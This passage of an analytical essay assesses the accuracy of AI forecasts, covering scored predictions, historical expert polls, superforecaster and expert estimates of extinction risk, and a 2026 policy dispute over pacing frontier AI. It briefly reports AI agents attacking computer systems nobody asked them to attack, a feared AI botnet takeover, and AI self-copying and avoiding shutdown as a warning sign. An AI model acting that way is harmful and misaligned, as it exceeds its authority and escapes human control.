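| AI can't do a certain thing | 8 | 1 held, 2 failed, 5 open |
| A test is hard for AI | 9 | 1 bet failed; in 8 group forecasts, AI beat the forecast 7 times and fell short once |
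| AGI will arrive by a certain date | 6 | 6 open |
| Slogans | 2 | 1 failed, 1 open |

Of the two slogans, "The Game is Over!" cannot be tested, and "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was wrong about 2022.

Claims about trends did fairly well, but there are only four of them, so one different verdict would change that assessment. The kinds of claim differ more in how many can be scored than in how accurate they were. Enough has happened to score every claim about trends and tests, five of the nine about methods, three of the eight about what AI can't do, and none of the AGI dates. Planners would most like to know when AGI will arrive, but those forecasts have no track record yet.

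The 2022 tournament provides better evidence for trends, because individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend. A trend is therefore a good starting point, though the early trend on MATH was misleading.

Judging from a small sample, sceptical claims that something won't happen by a given date are a better bet than claims that a method will never achieve it. LeCun's example of the object on a table and the bet against image generators both relied on inferring a permanent limit from how models worked at the time, and both failed. Marcus's prediction that Tesla wouldn't ship fully self-driving cars by the end of 2023 held, as did most of the predictions on Brooks's 2018 list that had come due by January 2023. The predictions that held were mainly about when products would work dependably in the real world.

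### Would the pattern hold in another period?

Many of the failures in the table have the same cause, underestimating language models, so the seven forecasts that AI beat are much weaker evidence than seven independent failures would be.

Progress in language and mathematics was fast from 2022 to 2026, so anyone who always guessed "sooner" would have scored well on those subjects without knowing much. Earlier forecasters may instead have expected progress too soon. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions settled by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs of this bias.

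The same rule of thumb would have done very badly in the 1960s. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994.

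A poll published in 1973 allows a fairer test than famous quotations do, because it also includes people who made no bold claims. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists when 63 specialists expected AI at the level of a human adult:

| Expected wait | Specialists |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

If the 37 who chose 50 years or less had been right, such AI would have existed by about 2023. GPT-4 came out that year, but few people would say it matched an adult's general abilities. Only the most cautious 26, about two-fifths of the group, were right.

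People also remember some claims and forget others. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that the record is skewed towards optimism, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

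Some of the famous predictions may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Quoting only that part makes him look more foolish than he was, because he added that people would keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings. People still have that advantage over robots in 2026.

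### What older research found about experts

The best-known study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), seemed to show that expertise doesn't help. They used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They concluded that expert predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

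The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert opinion rather than, for example, a model. As a result, five people, including Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

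Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them, and the groups did differ:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

This still doesn't show that experts know more. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so the top row may reflect who joined the field. The table also doesn't show which group is right, so the study isn't a reason to ignore experts or to defer to them.

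*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up, examined individual cases and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. It appeared before Grace found the error, so its remarks on the poor reliability of predicted dates for AI need some caution, but its finding about models agrees with how well trend formulas did in the tournament.

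Hardly anyone has properly tested long-range forecasts, which is also a reason to give them less weight. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast had "reliable weather forecasts" arriving between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define how accurate "reliable" was. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and researchers seldom had a simple baseline for comparison, so a forecaster could look good by choosing easy questions.

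Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts, which people usually cite as evidence that forecasting fails beyond a few years, found that accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. Muehlhauser found the fall smaller than he had expected from the way people describe it. When the book was published, few of its ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of its 25-year ones had. Most questions in Tetlock's later tournaments, which made superforecasters famous, ran for only one to six months, so success on them is weak evidence that superforecasters can predict when AGI will arrive.

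### A good record on tests does not certify an estimate of catastrophe

The 2022 tournament was partly meant to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters share a view of long-term danger, and they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

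Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Accuracy on these 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI, couldn't identify the better estimate, though the two may not be equally good. Neither the superforecasters' good records nor the experts' better forecasts on MATH and olympiad gold are enough to show which estimate is right.

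A later project shows why test scores help so little. It brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, according to an interview with the institute's research director (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The worried group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the arguments and came to understand each other well, but their estimates hardly changed.

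The two groups agreed about capabilities. Both expected AI to exceed people in at least 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with probabilities of 88% and 90%. If all the danger comes from such systems, each group's estimate is a product:

chance of extinction = chance that such AI exists × chance that it then causes extinction

Dividing by the first factor gives about 28% for the worried group's second factor and 0.11% for the sceptics'. The two groups therefore disagree almost entirely about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond. A benchmark score is mainly evidence about the first factor, on which they nearly agreed.

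The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. They expected the best one to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other group's, if an independent evaluator concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They gave this only about a 1% chance of happening.

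The groups' forecasts were closer for a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, with the worried group giving 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon such disasters might happen, which matters when deciding what to fund this year but is no reason to do nothing.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected this kind of trouble. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

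Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, puts more trust in track records. A former journalist, he wrote sceptically in 2015 about the people worrying over AI and now thinks he was badly wrong. He gives their forecasts more weight because they took AI seriously before there was much to see, and because several of them later made good predictions. One projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion.

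He has a good argument for listening to this community, but it doesn't establish their estimates of danger, and he doesn't say that it does. He notes how much they disagree among themselves, and he remains extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% economic growth. Successfully predicting investment is also quite different from predicting what AI will do when nobody can switch it off. He works for the funder once called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported that community.

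### Speakers' interests

People on all sides of these arguments benefit from being believed. A laboratory attracts investors by saying its models will soon be extremely powerful, and customers by saying it can keep those models safe. LeCun has started a company whose success depends on language models leaving important problems unsolved. Marcus made his name as a critic of scaling, so saying that scaling had worked would badly hurt his reputation.

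A person's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Marcus was right about Tesla, and the laboratories' staff were right that models would keep improving as they got larger, though both had a stake in what they claimed. Such interests matter most when outsiders can't check a claim, such as one about what an unreleased model can do or how a company makes its safety decisions.

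A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff of the leading laboratories, including some senior executives, asked the US government in July to help build tools for slowing AI down. Their employers make money by developing AI quickly, so the request deserves some weight. But they asked only for tools to use if a slowdown became necessary, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. The signers also chose to take part, so their number doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

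### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

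On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He listed risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. One proposal was a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

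David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that compliance has fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small developers can't. In a hypothetical case, a $2 million assessment would take 0.2% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $10 million one.

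How much this matters depends on where the law sets the compute threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected to a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, about a hundredth of what the leading models use. That is four times the compute used to train PaLM but less than the estimates for GPT-4, so the law would cover models that were the best in the world in 2023 but are ordinary now. A higher cutoff would answer much of his objection, but it would also exempt smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which some safety advocates consider a serious danger.

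Karpf, whose politics are quite different from Sacks's, agreed that Amodei's company would benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to the September essay, he accepted that Amodei's concern was sincere but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. He also doubted that evaluators inside the company could stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earned, they would eventually apply for a job there. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wanted the government to regulate more firmly.

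Neither man's point about interests shows whether AI is dangerous. A rule can protect Anthropic from competitors and also prevent a disaster. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to look closely at the cutoff and at who pays the evaluators, but not to dismiss the incident that prompted the proposal. Amodei has also made some sacrifices. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks and pushed back its releases, although six weeks is a short delay for a company in the lead.

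Sorting the claims by kind is more helpful than sorting them by speaker. The incident is an observation that others can investigate. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development describes a trend that outsiders could measure if the laboratories published the data. The botnet forecast covers March to September 2027 but is only about what "could" be possible, so no outcome would prove it wrong, and it deserves the least weight of the three. Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely is even weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts such optimism without really arguing for it.

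Sacks's claims also vary in quality. His argument about fixed costs is specific enough for an economist to test, but his remark to CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026) is a slogan. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, than on government approval. Liability works well for ordinary harm, but a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters in dispute.

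### When a forecast changes a decision

Suppose preparing for an event means a loss of 1 unit, and facing it unprepared means a loss of 20. If the event has probability *p*, the average loss from doing nothing is 20 × *p*, so preparing is better when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%.

The tournament's superforecasters gave olympiad gold a probability of 2.3%, and its experts gave it 8.6%. For an event with these stakes, the expected loss from doing nothing would be 0.46 on the first forecast and 1.72 on the second. Preparing would therefore be justified on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters', even though both groups thought the event unlikely.

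If a planner trusts both groups equally and averages their forecasts, the choice of plan depends on which kind of average they use. The ordinary average is 5.45%, just above the threshold, while the geometric mean (the square root of the two forecasts multiplied together) is 4.4%, just below it.

Whether to prepare depends on the costs as well as the forecasts. The two groups' advice differs only if being unprepared costs between about 12 and 43 times as much as preparing. Below that range, neither forecast justifies preparing, and above it, both do. For many safety measures, it may be easier to tell which of these cases applies than to find out which group is right.

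This also makes the dispute about extinction less of an obstacle than it looks. At the superforecasters' estimate of 1%, a measure that would remove the risk is worth buying if it costs less than a hundredth of the loss. But few measures remove a risk entirely. If preparation prevents only a tenth of the damage, the probability needed to justify it is ten times higher, which in the first example means more than 50%. How well a safety measure works is often the least certain number in the calculation, and forecasts of AI progress don't estimate it.

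### Plans tied to dates and plans tied to capabilities

A planner can also wait for a warning, starting a safety measure when AI passes a certain test instead of having it ready by a set date, such as 2030. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Under their proposal, laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold.

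Dates are simple to plan around and suit work that takes years, such as training inspectors, but nobody has a good date to use. The median forecast for Metaculus's easier AGI question moved by more than a decade in the spring of 2022, and a change in wording shifted the 2023 survey's answer by 17 years. A plan built around one of these dates could be many years early or late.

A plan based on capabilities avoids this problem because it adjusts to whatever happens, but someone has to be able to measure those capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier OpenAI proposal and found that it covered overriding state laws in much more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods or assessors. Most of what the system needed didn't exist yet. A company can also abandon a measure, as OpenAI did when it dropped its risk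 category for persuasion in 2025.

The warning may also come too late for lawmakers to act. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the United States had passed no new law on the subject.

The earlier example can show how reliable a warning has to be. Let *q* be the chance that, if the event is coming, the warning arrives in time to prepare. Ignoring false alarms, the average cost of waiting is:

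*p* × (*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 20)

If the probability of the event, *p*, is 8.6%, waiting for a warning has a lower expected loss than preparing now as long as *q*, the probability that the warning comes in time, is above 44%. If *p* is 50%, *q* has to be above about 95%. Waiting is therefore a reasonable plan for unlikely events, but for likely events only if the warning is almost certain to come in time.

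The amount of warning before past AI advances varied a great deal. AI reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year before it reached gold, which would have been enough time for a plan that takes six months. On the MATH benchmark, the best score rose from about 7% in 2021 to 50% in June 2022, with little in between. Planners can't assume that a weaker version of a dangerous ability will appear early enough for them to prepare.

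Some conditions also depend on what others do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. This keeps Anthropic from being the only one to stop, but if every laboratory sets the same condition, each could keep waiting for the others and none might stop.

When to start a safety measure should depend mostly on how long it takes and how expensive it is to start too early. Slow, cheap work, such as developing capability tests, should begin now, because a plan that relies on test results is useless without them. Expensive measures that a company can adopt quickly, such as holding back a release, can wait for a test result. The proposed 60- to 90-day wait starts whenever a company has a new model, so it requires neither a date nor a capability test. That makes it easier to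 enforce, but it would also delay harmless models.

### How to write a claim that others can check

A bet made in August 2026 shows how much detail a checkable claim needs. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person that AI would bring explosive economic growth by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms.

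| What the claim needs | How the bet supplies it |
|---|---|
| An exact event | US output per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak |
| A named measure | A quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| A deadline | The last quarter of 2033 |
| A probability | $60,000 against $240,000, which breaks even at 20% |
| A rule for close results | Between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate decides |
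| A judge for disputes | A neutral person, whom the bettors will choose if they need one |

The previous peak is the highest quarter up to one year earlier, so an ordinary recovery doesn't count. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and rises to 98 a year later. It has grown more than 15% in a year but is still below the old peak, so the bet continues. At a steady 2% a year, output would take about seven years to rise by 15%, so normal growth isn't enough to win the bet either.

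The bettors also thought about less likely problems. Only humans count in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Later revisions of the data can't reopen the bet, and the payments rise with consumer prices. The last term in the table is the weakest, because the two sides might struggle to agree on a judge once they are in dispute.

MacAskill's side thinks the chance is at least about 20% and Moll's side thinks it is no higher, so the 20% is not anyone's forecast. The bet also tests only growth. Dangerous AI and an AI-driven 15% rise in output could each occur without the other, so a planner worried about catastrophe would need a separate claim about it.

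Armstrong and Sotala offer useful advice on restating vague claims. The new version should be the most reasonable one that evidence can test, and whoever writes it must not quietly strengthen an opponent's claim or weaken an ally's. The original speaker may still disagree with it.

Amodei's worry about the botnet could be restated as "By 12 September 2027, a named independent evaluator will report that a group of AI agents, without human help, took control of at least half the computers in a sealed test network of 10,000 ordinary machines (probability 30%)." Sacks's objection could be restated as "Within two years of the law taking effect, the number of American companies outside the five largest that train models above the cutoff will fall by at least a third (probability 60%)." These numbers are invented, and each man might want different ones. Testing the second claim would also require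 a comparison with a country without such a law, because small developers might stop training large models for other reasons.
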